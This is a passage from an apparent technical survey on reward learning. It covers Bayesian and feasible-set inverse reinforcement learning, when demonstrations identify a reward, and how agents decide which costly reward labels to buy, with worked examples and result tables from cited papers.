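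Bayesian IRL expresses such preferences as a prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines a prior with the expert's actions to get a posterior probability distribution over rewards. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) suggests a uniform prior when the designer knows only the range of the reward, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when rewards are probably close to particular values.

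A Laplacian prior centred on zero has density proportional to exp(−|r|/b). Its logarithm is −|r|/b plus a constant, so finding the most probable reward means subtracting a multiple of the total absolute reward from the objective, as Ng and Russell do. A Gaussian prior penalises the squared rewards instead. In the corridor, a penalty of c times the squared rewards would give the first cell a reward of −0.9/c (if that is within the bounds), which gets closer to zero as c grows but never reaches it. Only the most probable reward under the Laplacian prior contains exact zeros, and averaging over the posterior would replace them with small non-zero values.

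A Beta prior can express both bounds and sparsity, because it covers only a fixed interval and can put most of its probability near one end. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that Ramachandran and Amir suggested it, along with uniform and Gaussian priors. For rewards between 0 and 1, a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 1 gives each state a 63% chance of a reward below 0.01 and a 7% chance of one above 0.5.

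*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) replaces independent Beta priors with a Dirichlet prior, which makes the rewards non-negative and sum to 1 across all states. If an expert picks actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ), doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour, so the size of the rewards can be confused with the care the expert takes. Fixing the total reward means that only β can account for how consistent the expert is. A Dirichlet prior with small parameters is also sparse, since it tends to concentrate the total in a few states.

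### The average reward and the most probable one

Even with a sensible prior, the designer must decide how to extract one reward from the posterior. Choi and Kim argue against the usual choice, the posterior mean, using an example with five states in a chain. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to move right. The learner is given the three zero rewards and told that the other two lie between 0 and 1. Its priors for these two are Gaussians centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1.

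Under the posterior mean, the best action in the first state is to return there, which contradicts the demonstrations. Much of this error comes from the reward bounds. A Gaussian centred on 0.1 loses most of its lower half when the range starts at 0, which raises its average to 0.47. The bounds also lower the average for the last state from 1 to 0.54. The prior therefore peaks at the true reward but has a mean far from it. The most probable reward gave the correct policy even with a uniform prior, where the posterior mean was wrong in two states.

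Choi and Kim also tested whether using a good prior leads to a better reward. They drew the weights of random grid tasks from a Gaussian and gave each method ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The table shows the results on a 24 by 24 grid. Weight error is the distance between the learned and true weights, and lost value is how much lower the learned policy's value is than the expert's.

| Method | Weight error, 36 weights | Lost value, 36 weights | Weight error, 576 weights | Lost value, 576 weights |
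|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 | 13.87 | 1.06 |
| Most probable reward, true Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 | 2.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 10.74 | 2.38 | 13.72 |

With 36 weights, the true prior cut the weight error to a fifth but did not improve the policy. The prior helped the policy more with 576 weights, where each weight had less data. Maximum margin planning, an older method that Choi and Kim show is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior, came just as close to the true weights but produced much worse policies. The Gaussian penalty keeps weights small, and the true weights were small, so a low weight error here is weak evidence that the method learned what the expert wanted.

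### Rewards that rarely change

The reward may also change during a task. A robot that explores, then looks for water and finally goes home pursues three rewards in turn. This makes the ambiguity worse, since v can differ at every time step. In a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 steps, there are 6,250 reward values to find, and the policy determines only 5,000 of them.

Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward rarely changes during the task and look for the reward with the fewest changes. Problems of this type are usually hard to solve exactly because the number of possible sets of change times grows exponentially. Shehab and colleagues prove that a simple search solves this one in polynomial time. The search starts at the end of the task and extends an interval backwards for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy. When no such reward exists, it records a change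 and starts a new interval. Each check only requires solving a set of linear equations.

Whether an interval can have a constant reward does not depend on what comes after it. The reward chosen for a later interval does affect the values at the end of the one before. But if those end values change by δ(s), adding δ(s) to the value at every step of the earlier interval, and δ(s) − γE[δ(s′)] to its reward, restores the fit. The reward correction is the same at every step, so the reward stays constant within the interval. Extending each interval as far as possible is therefore safe, because a longer late interval only leaves fewer steps for the others to cover.

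In the experiments, the reward changed five times at random moments. The method found all five changes when given the expert's exact policy or 8 million demonstrations, but only 3.5 on average from 1 million demonstrations and 1.1 from 200,000. It missed changes because it allows for errors in the measured policy, and this margin is wider with fewer demonstrations. If visits are spread evenly, 8 million demonstrations give about 320,000 visits to each cell at each step. For an action with a 20% chance, the margin on the logarithm of its probability is then about 0.02. With 200,000 demonstrations it is about 0.14, while the smallest changes altered each reward by at most 0.1. A single constant reward could therefore fit across several real changes.

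Shehab and colleagues' other assumption is that a few features generate the reward at every step, with weights that vary over time. The method has to find these features, which the designer would supply in an ordinary linear model. It writes the reward at each time step as one column of a matrix. If every column is a weighted sum of K features, the rank of the matrix is at most K, so the method looks for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. Because minimising rank directly is hard, it minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and minimising their sum tends to push many of them to zero, much as a penalty on absolute rewards pushes rewards to zero.

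Shehab and colleagues tested this on a reward with one feature for a home cell and one for a water cell. The recovered features looked very similar to the true ones, but only after the team had aligned the two sets. Any mixture of the two features that spans the same set of rewards would have fitted equally well. A fairer test is whether the recovered reward still works after the grid changes. The team added walls to one new grid and "sticky" cells, which are hard to leave, to another. The table shows the average log-likelihood of optimal behaviour under each policy on these grids. Values closer to zero are better.

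| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Expert's policy from the old grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for an earlier method's time-varying reward | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Optimal for an earlier method's constant reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward came close to the best possible result, while three of the four results from earlier methods were worse than copying the old policy. The learner had the expert's exact policy, so the scores do not measure how well the method would transfer with limited data.

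Neither assumption limits the number of rewarding states. If a single rewarding cell moves at every step, the reward is sparse in the usual sense but changes 49 times in 50 steps. The method counts zero changes for a reward that assigns a different, fixed random number to each cell, even though that reward is not sparse in that sense.

### Deterministic transitions and the chequerboard

Deterministic transitions alone do not single out a reward, because they replace the average E[v(s′)] in the ambiguity formula with v(s′) for a single next state, but v can still be any function of the state. Knowing that the reward is deterministic does not help either, because the expert responds only to average rewards. Deterministic transitions become useful when combined with another assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

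Under that assumption, the formula must give the same r(s) for every action. Suppose actions a and b lead from s to the states sₐ and s_b. Setting the two versions of r(s) equal gives

v(sₐ) − v(s_b) = (λ/γ) · ln(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

The expert's choices therefore reveal the difference in value between any two states reachable in one step from the same state. If an expert with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, the left cell's value is 1.11 higher than the right cell's.

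Cao and colleagues call two such states linked, and use the same term for states connected by a chain of links. If s₁ is linked to s₂, and s₂ to s₃, the observer can add the differences to compare s₁ with s₃. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if all states are linked.

A 10 by 10 grid can fail this test. Suppose its cells are coloured like a chequerboard and the robot can move up, down, left or right. If it tries to walk into a wall, it bounces one cell in the opposite direction. Every move then changes the colour of the robot's cell, so the cells it can reach in one move all have the same colour, and no white cell is linked to a black one. The observer can compare cells of the same colour but not cells of different colours.

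With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white cell and −0.9 to every black one changes no behaviour. A robot that starts on black gains

−0.9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × (−0.9) + 0.729 × 1 + … = 0,

while one that starts on white always gains 1. As with potential-based shaping, the total depends only on where the robot starts, so it does not affect the expert's choices. The size of the bonus is also arbitrary, so white cells could be worth any amount more than black ones.

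This ambiguity matters when the robot can do something the expert could not. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a charging point on a black cell and 0 elsewhere, but the learner has recovered the version with the extra 1 and −0.9, and the robot can stay where it is. Under the learned reward, staying at the charging point earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 1, while staying on any ordinary white cell earns 1 per step, for a total of 10, so the robot stays on a white cell and never charges.

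The problem disappears if the expert can also stay in place. From a white cell, staying leads to white and moving leads to black. This links the two colours, so the reward is determined up to an added constant. Suppose λ is 1. If no cell earned a reward, the expert would choose each of the five actions 20% of the time. If white cells earned 1 and black cells −0.9, the expert would choose to stay 44% of the time when on a white cell and 7% when on a black one.

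A stay action in one cell would be enough, and so would a single wall that stops the robot instead of bouncing it back. But the comparison between the colours would then depend entirely on how often the expert stays in that cell. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that, in their result for two experts, small errors in the measured policy can cause large errors in the reward when the equations barely determine it.

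The reward can sometimes be identified even when transitions are random. If each move succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise sends the robot to one of the other three neighbours with equal probability, the expert's choices reveal differences between weighted averages of the neighbours' values. The four moves have linearly independent transition probabilities, so they give enough equations to recover the differences between the four neighbours' values. In general, the same condition on links applies if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

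Deterministic transitions can also help single out the reward when it depends on the action, if the reward stays constant over time and the task has a deadline. Kim, Garg, Shiragur and Ermon published a result of this kind in 2021, and Cao and colleagues generalise it. The final reward is known, so the value function v is known at the deadline, and the last decision leaves only one unknown number per state. Earlier decisions, made with the same reward but more time left, give more equations for these unknowns.

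A sufficient condition is that every state can be reached from every other and that the lengths of all round trips have no common factor greater than 1. The chequerboard fails this condition because every round trip on it has an even length. If the robot starts in a corner where it can stay, there is a round trip of length 1. The furthest cell is 18 moves away, so the theorem then guarantees that a task of 19 steps is long enough. However, the observer needs the expert's policy at every time step, which takes many more demonstrations than measuring one unchanging policy.

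### A unique reward can be the wrong one

In the two-room example, both rooms are linked, so an observer who assumes a state-only reward can infer only the flat reward, up to an added constant. If the expert is following the toll reward, this answer is wrong, although it explains every demonstration perfectly. The observer would predict that an expert with γ = 0.8 leaves A half the time, when the true figure is 73%. In the corridor, an observer who prefers sparse rewards would likewise miss a real penalty of −1 per step. More demonstrations of the same kind would not reveal either mistake.

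Demonstrations can sometimes show that an assumption is false. For a state-only reward, all the equations that compare actions must be consistent. The 10 by 10 grid with five actions gives 400 such equations for 100 unknown values, so most policies have no state-only reward that fits. Finding a state-only reward that fits is evidence for the assumption, but one also fits the two-room expert.

The observer also assumes a model of the expert. If the observer sets λ to 1 when it is really 2, the learned reward is half the true size, yet it again fits the demonstrations perfectly. The wrong scale does no harm if the robot pursues only the learned reward, but it does harm if the designer combines that reward with another, such as a cost for electricity.

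### Keeping every reward that fits

Some recent methods keep the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrations, called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study how to use this set to choose a policy for a new environment. They divide existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods pick any reward that fits and treat it as correct. On the chequerboard, that reward could include a large bonus for white cells. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss, which can be too cautious. Average-case methods weight the rewards by a prior and minimise the expected loss.

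The last two groups need bounds, because the feasible set is infinite. Multiplying a reward by a million leaves it compatible with an optimal expert's behaviour, but makes the possible losses a million times larger. A common remedy is to let each reward vary uniformly between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this apparently neutral prior favours some policies over others.

For example, suppose room A has one lever, and a robot there can either keep pulling it or walk to room B, which has two levers and no exit. The rewards for walking and for each lever are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The better lever in B has an average reward of 1/3, while the lever in A averages 0. Walking to B is therefore optimal with probability 65%, so an observer using this prior expects experts to go where there are more options, even before seeing any behaviour.

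Lazzati and Metelli construct priors under which every policy an expert could demonstrate is equally likely. They derive a formula for the average of the compatible rewards, called the centroid, and plan with it. This average is enough for planning because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over many rewards equals its value under the average reward.

The centroid of an optimal expert's feasible set explains the demonstrations, because if two rewards both make the expert's policy optimal, so does any average of them. This is consistent with Choi and Kim's warning about posterior means, since their posterior included rewards that contradict the demonstrations, whereas a feasible set excludes them. The centroid can still be far from the true reward. On the chequerboard, a range of white-cell bonuses centred on zero averages to no bonus, which is right only if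 the expert doesn't care about colour.

Brown and Niekum use the posterior over rewards to estimate how bad a given policy could be. Their example is a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift patients and should ask for more demonstrations if its possible loss is too high. The method samples many rewards from the posterior, calculates how much the policy would lose under each, and sorts the losses. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest loss is a 95% confidence upper bound on the 95th percentile of the policy's loss under the posterior. In tests on grid navigation and simulated driving, this gave tighter bounds than a worst-case calculation. The bound depends on the prior, and Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and leave the effect of others to future work.

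*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds a feasible set of rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. The designer states a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour can fall short of optimal, and the method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. The method can learn from people who are each good at a different part of the task.

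In one test, a 20 by 20 grid contained 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy method that fitted one reward to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as evidence of what they wanted.

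Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model that learned to judge sequences of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each demonstrator called one tool correctly and the others incorrectly. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32% across the tests, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would score.

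Constant rewards always remain in the set, because no demonstrator can fall short when all behaviour earns the same reward, so the method still needs a rule for choosing one reward. It picks the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy the designer believes is much worse, such as acting at random.

The stated limits must also be correct. Suppose a task is a single choice among three machines, with rewards that are never negative and add up to 1. One demonstrator always uses the first machine and another always uses the second, and the designer states that each loses at most 0.2. If the true rewards are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the second demonstrator loses 0.4. The method therefore excludes the true reward, and no further demonstrations can restore it.

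## Paying for reward labels when rewards are fixed or noisy

Even unlimited demonstrations leave some questions about a reward unanswered. A reward label can answer such a question directly, but labels take money or effort to collect. In active reinforcement learning, deciding which labels are worth collecting is part of the task. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to see the reward. If it looks, it incurs a query cost c, measured in the same units as the reward. If it doesn't look, it still receives the reward but never learns what it was. It tries to maximize total reward minus total query costs.

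### What a label is worth when the reward is fixed

Suppose a robot can use either of two charging points. Each gives a fixed reward, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a label revealing that reward costs 1. Without labels, the robot earns 0.5 per charge on average. If it buys a label for the first point, it can stay there when the reward is above 0.5 and switch otherwise, which raises its average to 0.625. The label adds an average of 0.125 to each later charge, so it recovers its cost after eight of them.

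A second label for the same point is worth nothing, because the robot already knows what it would show. A label for the other point may be worth buying, depending on the first result. If the first point gave 0.9, the other has a 10% chance of being better, by 0.05 on average if it is, so knowing its reward adds an average of 0.005 per charge. The label costs 1, and trying the other point loses an average of 0.4 in reward, so it takes 280 later charges to recover the total. If the first point gave 1, the robot should never buy a label for the other, since it knows that 1 is the highest possible reward.

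With K options and fixed rewards between 0 and 1, the learner needs at most K labels. Its regret, including query costs, is at most K(1 + c) however long it runs.

### When to stop asking about a noisy reward

This limit no longer applies when rewards are noisy. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a trial of two cheap treatments in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 per patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. Another evaluation might show which is better, but knowing that might not be worth £5,000.

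*Active Reinforcement Learning*, by Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier, explains how paying for labels changes the worst case. It takes roughly 1/Δ² labels to tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse option loses only Δ, so finding the better one loses about 1/Δ in total. A learner that picks the worse option for all T rounds loses ΔT. These losses are equal when Δ = 1/√T, which gives the √T rate mentioned earlier.

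When each label costs c, telling the options apart costs about c/Δ², however small the difference Δ between them. This equals ΔT when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), so the worst-case regret is of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With c = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 when labels are free. Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, including its dependence on c. The ⅔ exponent also applies when the learner can pay to see the rewards of options it did not choose, a variant covered in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024).

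Standard exploration methods don't help an agent decide whether to pay for a reward label. As Schulze and Evans explain, an optimistic agent plans as if its hopeful estimates were true, so it has no reason to pay to learn the rewards. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because it treats a randomly drawn reward function as the truth. A Q-learner learns never to pay for a label, because doing so always earns it less than taking the same action without the label, by the label's cost c.

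In a bandit, the best plan is to buy labels for a while and then stop for good. After a round without a label, the learner has learned nothing and has fewer rounds left in which to use new information, so a label that was not worth buying in that round is not worth buying later. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that a learner loses nothing by following this two-phase plan, even when some options cost more to observe than others.

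Stopping as soon as the next label isn't worth its price is too early, because a series of labels can be worth buying even when one alone isn't. Suppose options A and B each give a reward of 0 or 1, and after ten labels each, A has given a 1 six times and B four times. No single label can raise B's average above A's, so the next label on its own seems worthless. But if all success rates were equally likely beforehand, there is a 20% chance that B is better. Committing to A therefore loses about 0.02 per round on average, or roughly 200 over 10,000 rounds. A short series of labels could prevent much of that loss.

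Krueger and colleagues therefore propose estimating how many labels in a row it would take to change the learner's choice. For A and B, their formula gives ten. The learner keeps requesting labels while the total price of those labels is below an adjustable constant times the expected loss from committing now. At c = 2, ten labels cost 20, far less than 200, so it continues. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it was more reliable across the two prices. Two of the alternatives ignored the price of labels.

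Tucker and colleagues give a stopping rule with a guarantee. Their learner stops asking once it is confident that no other option could be better by more than

(8c·ln(2kT/δ)/T)^(1/3),

where k is the number of options and δ the permitted chance of failure. For two options, 100,000 rounds, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 0.11. The rule is very cautious. If the options average 0.6 and 0.5, 500 labels for each would identify the better one more than 99.9% of the time, at a total cost of about 1,050 including lost reward. The guarantee allows for over 10,000 labels.

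A simpler method sets the number of labels in advance. If an ordinary bandit algorithm's regret after N labels is at most K√N, where K is now a constant for that algorithm, its average regret per round is at most K/√N. If the learner buys N labels at price c each and uses what it learned for T rounds, its total regret, including the price of the labels, is at most about cN + TK/√N. This bound is smallest when N = (TK/2c)^(2/3). With K = 1, c = 1 and 100,000 rounds, the learner buys 1,357 labels. If labels become eight times as expensive, it buys a quarter as many and the bound on its total regret doubles.

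Ties for the best option cause a different problem. Merlis, Efroni and Mannor (2021), in *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that when rewards must be queried, problems with one best option differ fundamentally from those with several. A tie is harmless in an ordinary bandit because either choice is right, but a learner that must query rewards can waste queries trying to tell the tied options apart.

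### States that every policy visits

In an MDP, the agent also has to decide where to request reward labels. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with the "long-Y", a corridor that forks at the far end into two final states. The agent passes through every corridor state in every episode, so those rewards add the same amount to its total whichever branch it takes. Only the two final rewards can affect its choice, so a corridor label is never worth requesting, however small the penalty for a request or uncertain the reward. Choosing well can therefore take far less information than estimating the whole reward function.

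If the fork comes at the start, as in an example from Schulze and Evans, every reward on either branch affects the choice, so the agent has reason to ask for labels everywhere. The agent has to know the transitions to tell these cases apart. It can learn them without paying, since it always sees the next state, so it may be best to explore first and buy labels later.

The argument assumes that a label gives no information about other rewards. Suppose the corridor and one of the branches each contain a mud cell. If the designer knows that all mud has the same reward, a label for the mud in the corridor also gives the reward of the mud on the branch, so it may be worth buying. Knowing the state representation can therefore make a label valuable when it would otherwise be worthless.

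Krueger and colleagues tested several rules over 4,096 episodes with query costs of 1 and 10. One rule estimates how much better the agent would do per episode if it knew a particular reward exactly. It then sets the number of labels to

(episodes left × value of knowing the reward) / c,

times an adjustable constant, which they set to 1. The agent began with an independent normal prior for each reward, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the end of the long-Y, knowing one of the final rewards lets the agent take that branch when the reward is positive and the other when it is negative. That is worth 0.40 per episode, so at c = 1 the formula initially allows about 1,630 labels. For a corridor state, the value is 0 and the rule buys none.

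This rule did better than the other rules in the long-Y. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it collected more reward than any other but asked for so many labels that it did worse overall. A rule that chose how often to ask by simulating different numbers of labels did better in the chain. Results in a small grid were similar. When labels cost 10, never asking did remarkably well in the chain. The task was hard to learn, and the prior already made the agent optimistic. Krueger and colleagues do not regard these experiments as a rigorous comparison.

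Schulze and Evans treat the agent's beliefs as part of the state, which makes buying information an ordinary planning problem. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, searches through simulated futures in which the agent buys labels and then uses them. On 25 random MDPs with five states and three actions, it averaged 60.2, compared with 55.7 for a rule under which the agent buys a label the first N times it takes each action. But on a ten-state task with an early fork and 50 episodes, BAMCP++ scored 32.9, compared with 42.9 for the simpler rule. The search has to simulate many good decisions after a purchase before the purchase looks worthwhile, and this gets harder as tasks get longer.

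The simpler rule also benefited from the choice of tasks. Every reward was 0 or 1, which limits the noise, so one value of N suited all the actions. Schulze and Evans point out that if some rewards had a variance of 1 and others 1,000, the agent would need many more labels for some actions than for others.

### Deterministic transitions with noisy rewards

Knowing that transitions are deterministic makes them quicker to learn. Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* studies an agent that sees every reward for free, though the rewards are noisy. The agent can map the transitions by trying each action once in each state, and it can reach untried actions in other states by routes it already knows.

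A grid of 100 positions with five actions in each has 500 position-action pairs to try. Under Ortner's bound, the agent needs at most 100 steps for each pair, or 50,000 in all, and it will usually need far fewer. Once the agent has tried them all, only the average rewards remain uncertain. The remaining problem resembles a bandit problem, but there are 5¹⁰⁰ policies, far too many to treat each as a separate option. Ortner's algorithm, UCycle, therefore keeps an upper-confidence score for each of the 500 pairs.

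With deterministic transitions, any fixed policy eventually repeats a cycle of states. UCycle finds the cycle with the highest average score, moves to it and repeats it until the number of times it has tried some action in the cycle has doubled. Then it recalculates the scores and chooses again.

The doubling prevents the agent from changing cycles too often. Suppose there are two states, and the agent earns ½ for staying in either and nothing for moving between them. If it always goes to the state with the higher score, the less-tried state soon has the higher score, so the agent stays for two steps, moves and repeats. It averages ⅓ per step instead of ½, and its regret grows in proportion to time. UCycle also alternates between the two states, but its number of moves grows only logarithmically.

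The main term in UCycle's regret bound is of order A·ln T/Δ, where A is the total number of actions across all states and Δ is the gap between the best cycle's average reward and the next best. A second term accounts for the steps lost when changing cycles. Ortner proves that no algorithm can improve on the order of the main term when there are at least twice as many actions as states. Regret bounds for general MDPs also depend on how long it takes to get from one state to another, but in UCycle's bound this affects only the second term.

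The two kinds of determinism therefore leave different things to learn:

| Transitions | Rewards | Still to learn after one observed try of every action |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | Nothing |
| Deterministic | Noisy | Average rewards |
| Random | Deterministic | Transition probabilities |
| Random | Noisy | Both |

If the agent has to pay for labels, the third row is cheaper than the second because it takes only one label per action, although the agent has to keep acting to learn where the actions lead. In the second row, the agent may have to return to the same states and pay many times.

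### When the reward belongs to a known class

So far, the number of labels has grown with the number of states or actions. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) shows how a designer can avoid this by restricting the form of the reward. In its model, each state-action pair is either good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. A person answers "good" with probability f(s,a), so the answers are random, but the reward is deterministic and equals 1 exactly when f(s,a) is above ½.

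The agent first explores without rewards and records the states and actions it meets. It then chooses which of them to ask a person about. The designer specifies a set of possible functions f. For each new question, the agent considers pairs of these functions that nearly agree on the earlier questions and picks the recorded state and action on which any such pair disagrees most. This choice does not depend on the person's answers, so the agent can prepare all its questions in advance and send them as one batch.

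Let D measure the complexity of the class of possible functions. Roughly speaking, it is the length of the longest list of questions in which the answers so far never settle the next one. For a linear model with d features, D is of order d. Kong and Yang prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned reward is correct for every record in the pool after a number of questions of order

(D² + D·ln(1/δ)) · (ln D)² / Δ².

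If the task has H steps and each step has its own reward function, the total is of order H·D²/Δ², ignoring logarithms. Neither expression contains the number of states.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- **The true f belongs to the class.** If the person's answers depend on lighting and no function in the class does, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many questions the agent asks.
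- **The class is simple.** If every state can have its own unrelated probability, D grows with the number of states and the saving disappears.
- **The answers have a margin.** The probability f must differ from ½ by more than Δ everywhere. A person who is right at least 80% of the time gives Δ = 0.3, and one who is right 55% of the time gives Δ = 0.05, which multiplies the bound by 36.

The margin also explains why the number of questions does not depend on how good the final policy has to be. With numerical rewards, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many labels. Here the agent only has to determine whether each probability is above or below ½. Once its estimate is within Δ of the true probability, rounding gives the exact reward, so further labels cannot improve the result.

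The bound applies to the number of questions the agent asks the person, not the number of steps it takes in the environment. With an unrestricted table of states, the number of exploration steps still grows with the number of states and the accuracy required of the policy. Because the agent collects no rewards while exploring, it can use the same exploration for several tasks.

In a simulated MDP with a linear reward, the method needed about 70 questions to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, while a learner that did not choose its questions needed about 200. With the number of questions fixed, the average loss fell from 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.005 at a margin of 0.1. Kong and Yang leave tests on larger, realistic tasks to future work.

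### Labels that vary from person to person

Human labels are often noisy even when the reward is fixed. Suppose exactly one of 100 positions is rewarding, and a person labels each position correctly 80% of the time. A designer who treats the labels as exact buys one per position and gets about 20 empty positions marked as rewarding. Taking a majority vote over 17 independent labels per position reduces the expected number of errors to about 0.3, but requires 1,700 labels.

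Asking some questions twice is a cheap way to check for noise. If each answer is independently right 80% of the time, two answers about the same position will differ 32% of the time, and the chance of no disagreement over 20 positions is less than one in 2,000. But agreement shows only that the labels are consistent. A person who remembers the first answer will repeat it, and one who misunderstands the task may make the same mistake every time. In either case, 17 answers to the same question contain little more information than one.

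Kong and Yang's theorem assumes that the person's answers are independent. It also defines the correct reward as the answer the person gives most often, so the method cannot detect a consistent mistake. If the person usually calls a bad action good, the method will learn, with high confidence, that the action is good.

When many people label an action and 55% call it good, the others may have made mistakes or may want something different. Rounding gives the action a reward of 1 in both cases. If people's preferences differ, the designer has to decide how to combine them, and collecting more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the 55%.

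The noise in a comparison depends on the pair. Under the earlier formula with β = 1, a person prefers the better answer more than 99% of the time when the rewards differ by 5 points, so a learner that already expects that gap learns little by asking. Comparing two nearly identical answers is also uninformative, because they differ in too few features. For training language-model reward models, *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) recommends choosing pairs with moderate differences in reward while also covering a wide range of answers.

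### Choosing which records to label

A designer often has a fixed labeling budget instead of a price per label. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) start with a log without rewards and choose a limited number of states to label. They then set the missing rewards to zero, as in UDS, and train a policy. The learner applies each label only to the state it was bought for and does not fit a reward model to predict the others.

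No simple rule for choosing which states to label worked in every task. In a task with two rooms, where the best possible return was 1, labeling a random half of the states gave an average return of 0.7. Favouring the states that appeared most often in the log gave only 0.2, because the log rarely included the states linking the two rooms. In a task with a cliff, with 30% of states labeled, random choice gave −1,275 and favouring common states gave −463. The best rule in that task, which updated the policy after each label and favoured the states the new policy visited, gave −93.

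Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best sets of states. There are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 states from 50, but repeatedly adding the state that improved the policy most came close to the best result in fewer than 1,000 trials. This search is still demanding, because each trial requires training a new policy and measuring its true return.

In deterministic tasks, the best sets began with the goal and then added states along the best route. When transitions were random, they also included nearby states from which the agent could return to the route. The best sets included traps early, because an unlabeled trap is assumed to have a reward of zero and so looks no worse than an empty cell. A designer who knows r_min could use it for the missing rewards instead of zero, but this would make the agent too cautious, as described earlier.

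Keeping the labels to train a reward model reduces the number needed. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a two-part bound on the policy's loss. One part depends only on the log, so labels can't reduce it. The other depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the states and actions the best policy would visit. Uncertainty elsewhere does not affect this part, much as the corridor rewards in the long-Y do not affect the agent's choice.

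The best policy is unknown, so the SURE method uses the current policy as a guide. It finds the records with the highest estimated values and scores each unlabeled record by how likely it is to lead towards them. It multiplies this score by a measure of the reward model's uncertainty, buys the label for the record with the highest product, and updates the model and policy. To avoid relying too heavily on early estimates, it also gives some weight to every unlabeled record.

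The table shows the percentage of states that each method had to label to reach 95% of the return achieved with all labels. The methods in the two middle columns use only one part of SURE's score.

| Task | SURE | Uncertainty only | Route to high value only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

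The logs are large, so 0.20% of the medium maze's log is still about 4,000 labels. When the reward was exactly linear in eight known features, SURE needed 12 labels from a log of 4,096 steps, compared with 132 for random choice. Eight exact labels would have been enough to determine the weights, so most of the saving in that test comes from knowing the features. In the mazes and the running task, the method had to learn the features from data.

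Zhang and colleagues took their labels from the tasks' own reward functions, which label consistently. SURE also queries each record only once. With human labels, a designer would have to divide the budget between labeling new records and relabeling old ones, and these experiments do not test how to do that.

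## Preparing an agent for rewards it has not been given

In most of the cases so far, the agent trains for one task. A household robot may get a new task every day, and training a new policy for each one takes time. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a log of transitions before anyone gives it a reward function. When it receives one, it has to perform well on it without further training or planning.

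The agent first compresses the reward function into a code z, a list of d numbers, and then runs a policy π_z prepared for that code. In the grid, a reward function assigns a number to each of 1,000 states. If z has only 50 numbers, many reward functions share a code, and the agent behaves the same way for all of them. A designer who knows something about future rewards can choose which differences between reward functions the code preserves.

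### How the forward-backward method works

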